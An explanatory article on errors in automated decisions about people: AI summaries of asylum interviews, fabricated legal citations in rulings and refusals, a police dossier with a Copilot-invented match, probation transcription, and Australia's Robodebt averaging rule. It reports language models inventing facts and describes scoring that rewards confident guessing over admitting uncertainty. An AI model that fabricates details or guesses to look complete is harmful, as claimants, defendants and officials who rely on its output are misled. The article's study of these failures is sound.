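# "Computer says no": AI errors in sentencing, benefits and other decisions about people

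## What "computer says no" means, and the argument that it is a hazard of its own

"Computer says no" is a British catchphrase for staff who defer to a screen against common sense. The television sketch show *Little Britain* popularised it in 2004. In the sketches, a bank clerk named Carol Beer, played by David Walliams, types each customer's request into her computer and answers "Computer says no", however reasonable the request. If the customer asks her to try anything else, she shrugs. The American police series *Hill Street Blues* had already used the phrase in 1981, and it is also the title of a 1970 East German short film in which people overrule a computer and turn out to be right. According to UMass' *Our Time*, a catalogue entry for the film, an expert from Moscow and another from Berlin deliver an amplifier to Radio Havana at short notice, even though computer calculations indicate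 that it can't be done.

The advertising executive Rory Sutherland compares the phrase "computer says no" to "jobsworth", an older British word for someone who hides behind petty rules. Sutherland (2026), in *The 'airport effect' that's ruining modern life*, also links it to what behavioural scientists call defensive decision-making, in which people choose more to avoid blame than to get a good result. *Computer says no* (2025), by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, applies the phrase to software that helps to decide about benefits, school grades, organ transplants and policing. Courts, immigration departments and insurers use such software too, and some of its output is false. The dispute is over whether these errors are a distinct hazard or ordinary official errors made with a computer.

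### The path of one claim

A consequential decision is a decision by an authority or company that changes a person's liberty, income, legal status, care or family life, such as a prison sentence or an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Legal definitions differ. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* calls a decision "significant" if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, instead covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It doesn't mention sentencing, and it exempts tools that officials use solely to summarise or draft material for human review.

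That exemption leaves out a lot, because a false summary can do as much damage as a false score. In the wider sense used here, an automated decision system is any software whose output makes, recommends or informs a consequential decision.

Suppose that Dana, who cleans offices part-time and lives with her disabled son, claims help with her rent. Her file holds an application form, payslips, bank statements and the transcript of a telephone interview. Mistakes can enter the file before any software runs. Dana may tick the wrong box, or her employer may report a four-week wage as a monthly one. She could catch these mistakes if the agency showed her the file. The agency's software then condenses the file into half a page for the caseworker who will act on it. Dana said in the interview that her brother drives her son to school, but the software writes that he lives with her and earns a wage,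 which nothing in the file supports.

The caseworker is the first person who could stop this error, by opening the transcript and looking for the brother. But that takes time, and the agency bought the software to save time. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" requires a reviewer who has training and the authority to override, considers the primary evidence, does not default to the system's output, and has enough information to understand the output's purpose and limits. Dana's caseworker has the authority and the training, but she also has forty files to clear by Friday, so she adds the brother's wage to the household income and cuts the award without opening the transcript. A colleague may later sample her decisions for quality, but if he compares the decision with the half-page and not with the transcript, he will find no discrepancy.

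If the agency mentions the brother's earnings in its letter, Dana will see the mistake at once, but if it says only that her household income is over the limit, she will probably look for the mistake in her payslips. She can appeal, but she will have to do so before a deadline, on a reduced income, and prove that somebody does *not* live with her. The appeal tribunal is the last body that could stop the error, and it can do so only if someone shows it the transcript.

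Parts of this story have a real counterpart in the British asylum system. Since April 2026 the Home Office, the interior ministry, has used a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) draws on government papers and on documents that the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, obtained. Home Office specialists checked 203 of the summaries, passed 139 and failed 45. A summary fails if the specialists find it useless as an orientation to the case or give it a low mark for factual consistency, so 45 is not a count of invented facts. The count may also miss some bad summaries, because leaving out the most important facts lowers the mark for relevance, and a low relevance mark cannot fail a summary.

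Asylum seekers are allowed to correct the record of their interview but not to see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it used AI. Ministers answer that caseworkers still read every document. In the pilot, officials with the tool took 23 minutes less on average to get through transcripts, a reduction of 32%. Illingworth thinks the summary led them to spend less time on the record. Some of the reduction could instead come from officials reading faster because they already knew the outline of the case, and we can't tell from the timing alone how much each explanation contributes.

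### Rules, scores and language models

Dana's half-page came from a language model, a system trained to predict text. It builds a passage by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of what came before, and it does this in the same way whether the resulting sentence is true or false. A statement of fact or law that nothing in the source supports is called a fabrication or hallucination. Agencies use language models to summarise files and transcribe meetings, and they can also use them to draft the reasons for a decision. The legal scholars Pasquale and Malgieri object to this last use in particular. They argue that a model can plausibly imitate the explanations people wrote in similar cases, but cannot reliably do what due process requires, which is to identify the grounds for a decision against someone.

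Fixed-rule software is older and simpler. Programmers turn a statute or policy into instructions (if household income exceeds this limit, reduce the award by that much), and the program carries them out the same way for everyone, without making anything up. It typically fails through a rule error, in which the software runs as written but gives a false result because the rule or the data is wrong. If the program had treated Dana's four-week wage as a monthly one, it would have understated her income by nearly 8%, because a year has thirteen four-week periods but only twelve months. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the agency would have overpaid her and perhaps demanded the money back.

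A risk score is a number or band that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as commit fraud or reoffend, based on records of other people. An agency usually picks a threshold and treats everyone above it as worth investigating. An honest claimant above the threshold is a false positive, and a fraudster below it is a false negative. If officials lower the threshold without changing the model, they will miss fewer fraudsters but flag more honest people. A false positive harms the claimant, while a false negative harms taxpayers or, in sentencing, a future victim.

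The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. The department says staff will make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). But a review is itself a burden. Big Brother Watch reports that thousands of people had their housing benefit suspended or ended because they did not respond to a review in time.

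### The argument

Those who think that such errors are a separate hazard reason roughly as follows.

1. The outputs of automated decision systems are sometimes false, and some of them contain invented facts.
2. Officials often pass the false outputs on.
3. The person affected often cannot get the error corrected.
4. One fault can affect many people.

Therefore, these errors need treatment that ordinary human error does not.

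Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, which is only that errors sometimes happen. These include rule errors, false positives and fabrications, such as the Canadian immigration refusal that cited job duties the applicant had never had. People do dispute how often errors happen, which the premise doesn't specify.

The second premise, that officials often pass false outputs on, matters because much of this software only feeds into decisions that officials make. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that social programmes use AI largely for client support, back-office work and fraud detection. If officials caught the errors, they would remove most of the danger. They may not catch them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output, or to stop looking, when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential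 Decisions* (Ji, 2026) reviews research in which decision support weakened operators' judgment even though they kept formal authority. The British data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, but this falls some way short of showing that officials often pass on false outputs.

The third premise concerns contestability, which is the affected person's practical ability to learn of an error, challenge it and have it corrected. Wei (2020) noted that people affected by American benefits decisions often have no meaningful recourse, and may not even know that software played a part. In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires safeguards only for significant decisions taken with no meaningful human involvement. There are four: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human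 intervention and a way to contest the outcome. If the caseworker's look at Dana's half-page counts as meaningful involvement, Dana has no right to these safeguards under the act and must rely on the ordinary appeal.

Correction can also come very late. Big Brother Watch describes a London mother of three, whom it calls Maya, whose housing benefit was wrongly stopped in 2021. She built up about £20,000 in rent arrears and faced eviction before her council admitted the mistake three years later and paid her £19,281.06. Her lawyers believe a fraud-risk algorithm caused the cut, but Big Brother Watch cites no finding that it did.

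The fourth premise concerns shared error, where one fault makes many decisions wrong at the same time. The standard example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which applied one wrong rule for calculating welfare debts to a great many people. According to Big Brother Watch, a DWP system wrongly flagged more than 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud, but these errors need not come from a single fault that someone could fix, because a risk model flags some honest people even when it works as intended.

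A little arithmetic shows how the premises work together. Let software handle *N* cases and let a share *p* of its outputs be false. If officials catch a share *c* of the false ones, and the people affected get a share *a* of the remainder corrected, the number of wrong decisions left standing is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*).

Suppose a program processes 100,000 claims and gives false outputs for 2% of them (both figures are invented). If officials catch half of the 2,000 errors and claimants get a tenth of the rest corrected, 900 wrong decisions stand. If officials catch 95%, only 90 stand, with the same software. So we can infer little from the program's error rate without knowing how many errors are later caught or corrected. The formula does not capture the fourth premise, because it gives the same total whether 900 wrong decisions come from 900 unrelated slips or from one bad line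 of code.

### Two rival views

Some people accept all four premises but reject the conclusion because they think people make more errors than software does. On this view, Dana's half-page should be compared with what a tired caseworker would have written after skimming the same transcript, not with a perfect summary. Officials misread files, carry prejudices, reach different results on identical facts and pass on each other's mistakes, and the people they wrong have trouble appealing whether or not a computer is involved. Software at least treats like cases alike, and a programmer who finds a fault can fix it for everyone at once. Disability News Service's *Leaked DWP 'corner-cutting' plans reveal changes to checks on assessments* (2026), for instance, describes changes to the department's quality checks on disability assessments that could let more poor reports through. The article shows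 that human reports can be bad and the checks on them weak, but it gives no error rate to compare with software's, and the view depends on that comparison. If software does make fewer errors, special restrictions on it would leave more people with wrong decisions.

Others blame bad law and bad administration. On this view, software does what an agency sets it up to do, and the agency chose the rule, gave the caseworker forty files, wrote the vague letter and set the deadline for appeals. A clerk with a paper rulebook could do the same harm more slowly. Australia's automated penalties for welfare recipients fit this view at least in part. The government began suspending some of the penalties more than two years ago, and Brookes (2026), in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, attributes this to both an error-riddled IT system and failures to implement social security policy.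 South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of applicants for a social grant unconstitutional (Wits University, *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, 2026), and the government has appealed. Those who blame administration can treat that as a ruling on what a state may do to applicants, whatever tools it uses. They can even apply their argument to Carol Beer's bank. Vik (2016), in *The computer says no*, interviewed retired British bank managers about the years from 1960 to 2010 and traced their loss of discretion to the centralisation of authority and rising targets. If they are right, the remedy is better law and more discretion for counter staff, and rules aimed at the software would miss the cause.

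## Invented facts in case records, refusal letters and court rulings

A statement counts as a fabrication if nothing in its source supports it, even if it is true. If Dana's brother really did live with her, the software's sentence about him would still be a fabrication, because nobody had told the agency that he did. The source depends on the task. For a summary of an interview, it is the transcript, and for a quotation from a court, it is that court's published rulings.

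Fabrications are easy to confuse with other errors in the same half-page. A misreading gets wrong something that is in the source, for example if Dana had said she works eighteen hours a week and the summary gave eighty. An omission leaves out something that matters, such as her son's disability, though every remaining sentence may be true. A rule error, such as treating her four-week wage as a monthly one, can happen without a language model. Some cases are hard to classify. The claim that the brother lives with Dana could be called a wild misreading of the school run, but nothing in the transcript suggests a wage for him. The difference affects how errors are checked, because a caseworker can expose a misreading by finding one passage but has to go through the whole transcript to establish that something was fabricated.

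People also invent quotations, so a phantom quotation doesn't prove that a language model wrote it. That needs separate evidence in each case. In 2024, Canada's refugee board took away a man's refugee status because of a conviction for harassment in Hungary. He says the police force he once worked for invented the conviction. The board had to decide whether harassment was a "serious" crime, and it quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently held that it was. According to *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026), Judge Angus Grant found no such statement in any of the court's rulings. He would have overlooked a forgotten citation, or an accurate paraphrase without one, but this quotation appeared to settle the pivotal question, and he sent the case back in November 2026. Nobody has shown that software played a part. The board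 tells its members not to use AI in their decisions, and the man's lawyer suspects carelessness by someone who had misunderstood a large amount of case law.

### How a language model fills a gap

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the model summarises Dana's interview, "the text so far" consists of the agency's instructions, the transcript, and whatever part of the summary already exists. The model is therefore estimating

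P(next token | instructions, transcript, summary so far).

The transcript strongly affects these probabilities, so most of the summary will be right. But the model's training documents also affect them, and summaries of benefit claims usually state who lives in the household and what they earn. If the agency's instructions ask for a line on household members, the model reaches a point where such documents nearly always continue with a person and an income. The transcript doesn't include this information, but it mentions a brother who comes every morning, so the model may list him as a household member and make up an income for him.

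If the model gives "none stated" a probability of 60% and spreads the other 40% over plausible relatives (the figures are illustrative), a program that picks continuations in proportion to their probability will invent a relative two times in five. A program that always picks the most likely continuation will write "none stated" here, but it will invent a relative whenever that continuation is more likely. Unless the developers add a separate check, nothing compares the sentence with the transcript. Once the model has written that the brother lives in the household, that statement becomes part of the text it is continuing, which makes it more likely to add a wage for him.

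Developers can train a model to leave the line blank, and to some extent they do. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests push the other way. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that has a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing always beats a blank. They propose to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence that the tester wants. A guess then earns

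*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model gains by answering only when it is more than 90% sure. Their argument is mainly about questions that a model answers from memory. A summary has its source right there, so one would expect fewer inventions, but a developer who rewards complete-looking summaries will create the same incentive.

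False citations are the best-known result. The Upper Tribunal, which hears British immigration appeals on points of law, warned about them in *MS (Professional conduct; AI generated documents) Bangladesh* (2025). By October 2026, a barrister's running list of suspected and confirmed British cases had reached 100 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). False citations are also the easiest fabrications to catch, because a citation points to a public document. Anyone can check whether it exists, and in a lawsuit the other side has good reason to.

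A false detail about one person is harder to catch. There is no public index of Dana's relatives, so the detail can only be checked against a confidential transcript or Dana's own memory, and Dana may never see the sentence. It also doesn't stand out to a caseworker who has read hundreds of such files, because the model generated it for being likely in one. Lists of known cases are therefore probably a poor guide to which fabrications are common, since they contain the ones that somebody could look up.

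### How often it happens

Published error rates rarely count invented facts separately. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues, 2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. These tools search a database of real law and then have a language model write an answer from the results. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. But the researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it, so the total includes real cases wrongly described as well as invented ones. They ran the tests in 2024, and much stronger models have come out since, so the figures are probably too high for the best tools of late 2026.

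Agencies don't necessarily run the best tools, though. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the British Home Office produces its asylum summaries with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In live use, 45 of the 203 summaries checked (22%) failed, though a summary could fail without containing a factual error. Nobody has published a rate for invented facts alone in any tool that an agency uses to make decisions about people. This is a serious gap because much of the argument depends on *p*, the share of false outputs.

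### The refusal of Kémy Adé

In late February 2026, Canada's immigration department, IRCC, refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was a postdoctoral research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University. The department said her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), citing the *Toronto Star*, reports that the refusal letter listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. Adé had never done any of this work or mentioned it in her application.

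In a disclaimer at the end of the letter, the department stated that it had used generative AI to support the processing, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, haroldbasset's Slashdot summary of the *Star*'s article. The *Star* believed it was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal. Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not comprehend how any human being could have made the decision. According to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), which also relays the *Star*, the department answered that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in the decision-making. Vukelic asked the department to reconsider,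 and it reopened the file.

The department's rules on this are not entirely clear. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister from the same month, says the department does not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making" on applications. But it also lists generative AI "for creating summaries" among the technologies in use, along with a new internal chatbot that helps staff with writing, summarising and analysis. The department later told a reporter that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*.

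These statements can both be true if preparing a file is treated as separate from deciding on it. That separation would have made little difference to Adé. The refusal was based on the description of her duties, so whatever produced the description had largely settled the outcome, even if an officer then made the final decision.

It is much less certain that a language model invented the duties. The evidence for this is the disclaimer, the fact that the duties were false, and Vukelic's view that the software "hallucinated" them. Vukelic acknowledged that he had not seen what the officer saw. The published accounts mostly repeat one newspaper's report, so their number adds little evidence. The department has never confirmed that the false text came from a model.

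A mixed-up file would explain the same facts. Moving2Canada, an advice site for immigrants, points out that the refusal cited a completely different code in the national classification of occupations from the one Adé had used. An officer who opened the wrong record or typed the wrong code could have ended up, without any language model, with a list of duties that was accurate for somebody else. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes Chinook, a tool that Canadian officers already use to organise files and prepare reasons. The department says that Chinook contains no AI. The paper discusses it in connection with temporary permits, not permanent residence, so it may have had nothing to do with Adé's file, but it is the sort of software in which a person could attach text to the wrong applicant.

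The way language models fill gaps is also some evidence for a mix-up. A model given an immunologist's papers but no list of duties would most likely fill the gap with cell cultures and data analysis. Robot panels would be very unlikely unless the wrong code or another applicant's letter was already in the input, in which case the model may have accurately summarised the wrong material. That would be an error in the data, not a fabrication. Models do sometimes produce bizarre output, so this isn't decisive, but a mix-up seems at least as probable as an invention. The department could settle the question by releasing the generated text and the documents the software received.

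On either explanation, the officer's check failed to catch the error. The duties were nothing like those in the application, and the officer could have seen this from Adé's job title alone. Adé could correct the error because the department printed the false duties in the letter. If it had written only that she did not meet the work requirement, she would have had no specific mistake to identify.

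### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The British Home Office tested its summarising tool in two eight-week rounds in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both rounds, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker did. They judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete and removed them. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

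The department then had a sample of decisions from both groups marked for quality, found similar results, and concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality. But it had given caseworkers only the summaries that specialists had passed, removing the false ones it knew of, so the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would notice a false summary. The department also did not publish the size of the sample, which for the comparison group can't have exceeded 95 decisions, too few to reveal a small change.

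Critics and ministers both quote the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That was six of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey after the first round. Only six answered the second survey, and the department left out their answers. Byline Times (2025) relays a report that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. If that's right, it is more troubling than the 23%, because these users had seen only screened summaries. The specialists would have missed errors, and the true error rate in the pilot would have been above 9%. The fuller records might resolve this, but the Home Office refused a request for information about the evaluation, and the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the refusal in June.

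Caseworkers who doubted a summary had no quick way to check it, because it did not say where in the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, each statement came from. The designers had left such references out of the pilot on purpose, to keep the software simple. Some of the caseworkers interviewed said they had saved hardly any time as a result. In a legal opinion that the news service EIN reported, barristers stressed that the Home Office's tools write new text for the caseworker to consider instead of indexing the existing record. Although an index can hide a passage, it can't add invented facts.

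The tool went live on 27 April 2026. A week earlier the minister responsible, Alex Norris, had answered a parliamentary question about error rates by citing the pilot's figures and noting that specialists had checked every summary before use (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). He was then asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In his reply of 28 April, Norris described no check before use. He said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and that arrangements for feedback on the new tool were "being set out". So the department had dropped the pilot's one safeguard for keeping known bad summaries from caseworkers, and was still working out a replacement on launch day.

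Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, state that caseworkers do not have to verify the tool's output against the source. This seems to contradict Norris, but both can be right, because a caseworker can read a whole transcript, as her instructions require, without checking the summary against it line by line. She may even interpret ambiguous answers in the transcript to match the summary. Experiments on how officials check software are better evidence of whether this happens than the department's own evidence, which is thin. The 11 caseworkers it interviewed said that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are not good at recognising such influence on themselves.

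The sample of 203 summaries replaced the full check. Its failure rate was 22%, more than double the pilot's 9%. The two checks used different criteria, so the difference may not be a rise in errors, although the Open Rights Group treats it as one. The live check can pass summaries with missing information, which the specialists in the pilot rejected, but it also fails summaries just for not being useful. Illingworth adds that summaries that fail or raise a flag go to a second review, and that 30 of 56 failed again. If all 56 came from the 203, about 15% of the sample failed twice.

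The Open Rights Group also says the specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many it produced, and the percentage seems to be based on an estimate. Illingworth gets the same percentage by multiplying the department's average of 17,515 cases a month by four, for a total of about 70,000 summaries. Some cases may not involve a new summary, so the real total could be much lower.

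If 70,000 summaries had failed at the same rate as the sample, around 15,000 would have been faulty. Over four months, caseworkers sent seven reports to the inbox for errors. The estimate is rough, some failures are trivial, and people under-report through voluntary channels. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, caseworkers reported about one bad summary in two hundred. They either did not notice the rest or did not think them worth an email, and the department cannot tell which.

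The Home Office says the tools only help caseworkers find information in interview records and policy, and has promised updated evaluations. The independent inspector of borders is considering whether to investigate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Nobody has yet published an asylum refusal based on an invented detail in one of the summaries.

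However, the Home Office relied on an apparently invented document when it rejected the claim of a Moroccan woman who said she had fled forced child marriage, rape and years of violence. Its refusal letter cited a country policy note of July 2021 as saying that Morocco offered women like her enough protection. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, drawing on the *Guardian*, reports that neither an Upper Tribunal judge nor the department's own country policy team could find the note. In July 2026 the judge concluded that it had apparently never existed. He thought the references to it bore the hallmarks of AI, and he called such use, if it had happened, "an extremely serious failing".

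The department did not respond to that point. It did produce an unpublished internal note on Morocco, so a caseworker may have given a real document the wrong name. But in that note the department did not describe Morocco as generally safe for victims of domestic abuse or forced marriage. A wrong name would therefore explain the missing document but not the invented conclusion. The evidence that a language model was used is better here than in the Adé case, though it still consists of a judge's impression of the text.

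### Court rulings and a police dossier

Judges have also signed rulings containing fabrications, and two in the United States have confirmed that their staff had used AI. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. The same month Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit after lawyers pointed out that it contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Both judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. Wingate's law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and Neals's intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers. Both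 judges said the drafts had been released before the usual review.

Wingate's order is the more worrying of the two for people like Dana, because some of its false statements were about the case file rather than the law. Lawyers on both sides found them within days because they read every line of a ruling that mattered to their clients, but hardly anyone reads a benefits decision that closely.

Neither judge has been shown to have reached the wrong result because of the errors. A divorce case in Georgia comes closer, because the trial judge refused to reopen the divorce in an order that relied in part on two court decisions that do not exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, and the judge signed it. The wife appealed, and in June 2025 the state's Court of Appeals set the order aside in *Shahid v. Esaam* and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal judges suspected generative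 AI but did not establish that anyone had used it.

In 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, cited invented legal authorities in an extradition appeal. The service normally acts in these appeals for the country requesting the person, who may end up in a foreign prison. Invented citations usually come from private lawyers or people without a lawyer. Courts expect more from a public prosecutor than from a desperate litigant, and judges with many cases may be less likely to check its citations.

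Some judges now use such tools themselves. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that British immigration judges have official approval to prepare hearings and write decisions with a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, and that the backlog of asylum appeals has nearly doubled in a year. This does not mean that their rulings contain fabrications, but the judge who should catch an invented fact in a refusal letter may also be reading a summary of the appeal file.

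Invented facts can also influence decisions outside the courts, even when they are easy to check. In the autumn of 2025 West Midlands Police prepared a dossier for the local safety group that would advise on a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The dossier described trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but no such match had ever taken place. The group advised against admitting Maccabi's supporters, and they were kept out. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told members of Parliament that his officers had found the match through an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he wrote to them that it had come from Copilot, and he retired soon afterwards.

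The invented match was one of several items in the dossier, and the group might well have given the same advice without it. Anybody could have disproved it in a minute from a list of fixtures, but officers, their superiors and the members of the group all let it through. It took months and a parliamentary inquiry to find out that the match came from software.

### Notes of meetings in social work and probation

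Social workers increasingly record their visits and let software write the notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed social workers from 17 councils in England and Scotland for *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026). One said the software had written in a summary that a client had thoughts of suicide, when the client had said nothing of the kind. Others reported gibberish in place of what a child had said. Many also valued the tools, which saved them time and let them look at the person instead of a keyboard. Some spent a few minutes checking a set of notes and others up to an hour.

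Interviews like these can show that such errors happen but not how often, because the social workers could describe only the errors they had caught. A social worker is better placed to catch an error than Dana's caseworker, because she was in the room and can check the note against her own memory, at least if she reads it the same day. Whoever takes over the case a year later has only the note. If it mentions suicidal thoughts, a careful colleague will take that seriously, and it may affect whether a parent keeps a child at home.

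The same thing could happen in criminal justice on a larger scale. Probation officers in England and Wales use a tool called Justice Transcribe to record and summarise their meetings with the people they supervise. By July 2026 it had summarised more than 1.2 million meetings. No error rate has been published, but if, hypothetically, one summary in a thousand contained an important invented detail, more than 1,200 records would be affected.

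A probation note can reach a judge through a pre-sentence report, in which a probation officer describes a defendant's background, assesses the risk of further offences and proposes a sentence. Suppose that a man on probation tells his officer that his flatmate has started drinking again, and the AI summary of their conversation attributes the drinking to him. The officer, in a hurry, approves the note. A year later the man is in court for a new offence, and a different officer writes the report. She finds the note in his record, describes a relapse into alcohol misuse and rates his risk of reoffending accordingly. The judge reads this as a professional's finding. The defence can object, but the man would have to remember an old conversation and persuade the court that the record is wrong, perhaps after the recording has been deleted.

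This route is possible, but no publicly documented criminal sentence has rested on a fact that a language model invented. The nearest documented cases, such as the Georgia divorce and the Moroccan woman's asylum claim, concern other decisions, and both involved an invented document that somebody could look for. The lack of a known sentencing case is some evidence that officers and defence lawyers catch the worst errors, but it isn't strong evidence. A false statement in a pre-sentence report looks the same whether the defendant misspoke, the officer misheard or the software made it up, and a court that corrects it has no particular reason to ask which happened.

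## One wrong rule applied to many people

Software can also give false results without inventing anything, by applying a wrong rule. A program that treats Dana's four-week wage as a monthly one will make the same mistake about everyone else who is paid every four weeks.

An error in a rule-based system doesn't always affect many people. If Dana's employer mistypes her wage, the software will use the wrong figure, but only Dana will suffer. Systems without fixed rules can also make the same error in many cases. For example, a badly worded instruction to a language model could make it leave disabilities out of every summary. Even without computers, a ministry can mislead thousands of clerks by sending a wrong circular to all its offices, but clerks work slowly, and some will notice when a rule leads to absurd results.

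### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme commonly known as Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each fortnight's payment on their actual earnings in that fortnight. The department also had income totals from the tax office that covered longer periods, often a whole year. Its software spread each total evenly over the fortnights in that period and flagged a possible overpayment if the average was higher than the claimant had reported.

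Suppose that a shop assistant earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings, all of which she reports truthfully. Her income for the year is $13,000, so the software shows $500 in each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, which is a simplified version of the real rules. For each fortnight on benefit, the software calculates an overpayment of

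0.5 × ($500 − $150) = $175,

and over 13 fortnights this comes to $2,275. She actually owes nothing.

Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount all year, and it can err in the claimant's favour. If the shop assistant had been on benefit for the whole year and worked for the first half of it, the correct reduction would have been $425 in each of the 13 fortnights with work, or $5,525. Averaging would have given $175 in each of 26 fortnights, or $4,550. The false debts therefore fell on people who went on and off benefits as their work came and went. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, points out on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that students were particularly likely to have uneven earnings, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

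The department asked the claimant to explain the discrepancy instead of getting payroll records from employers. If she didn't reply or didn't send enough information, it declared that she owed the money. She therefore had to disprove the debt, although the burden of proof normally falls on the creditor. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so the shop assistant might have needed payslips that were several years old, from a shop that had since closed. The department collected the debts by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds and withdrawing money from bank accounts.

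According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Although the claims were unlawful, some people did owe money. When the department later recalculated their debts properly, the correct amount was at least as much as they had paid.

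### Why it lasted more than four years

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, that the plan would need new legislation. By early March they had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging, said no legislation was necessary, and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. According to passages that Beach quotes from the public inquiry, Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. Morrison has rejected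 the inquiry's findings against him.

Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and that he ruled the same way four more times that year. The department did not appeal, so the rulings cancelled only the debts of the people who had brought the cases, and the software went on averaging everyone else's income. Meanwhile, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the inquiry called an abuse of power.

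That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the department used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Her preface, reproduced in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, names four bodies that failed to hinder the scheme, including the ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the appeals tribunal. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of her recommendations, some only in principle.

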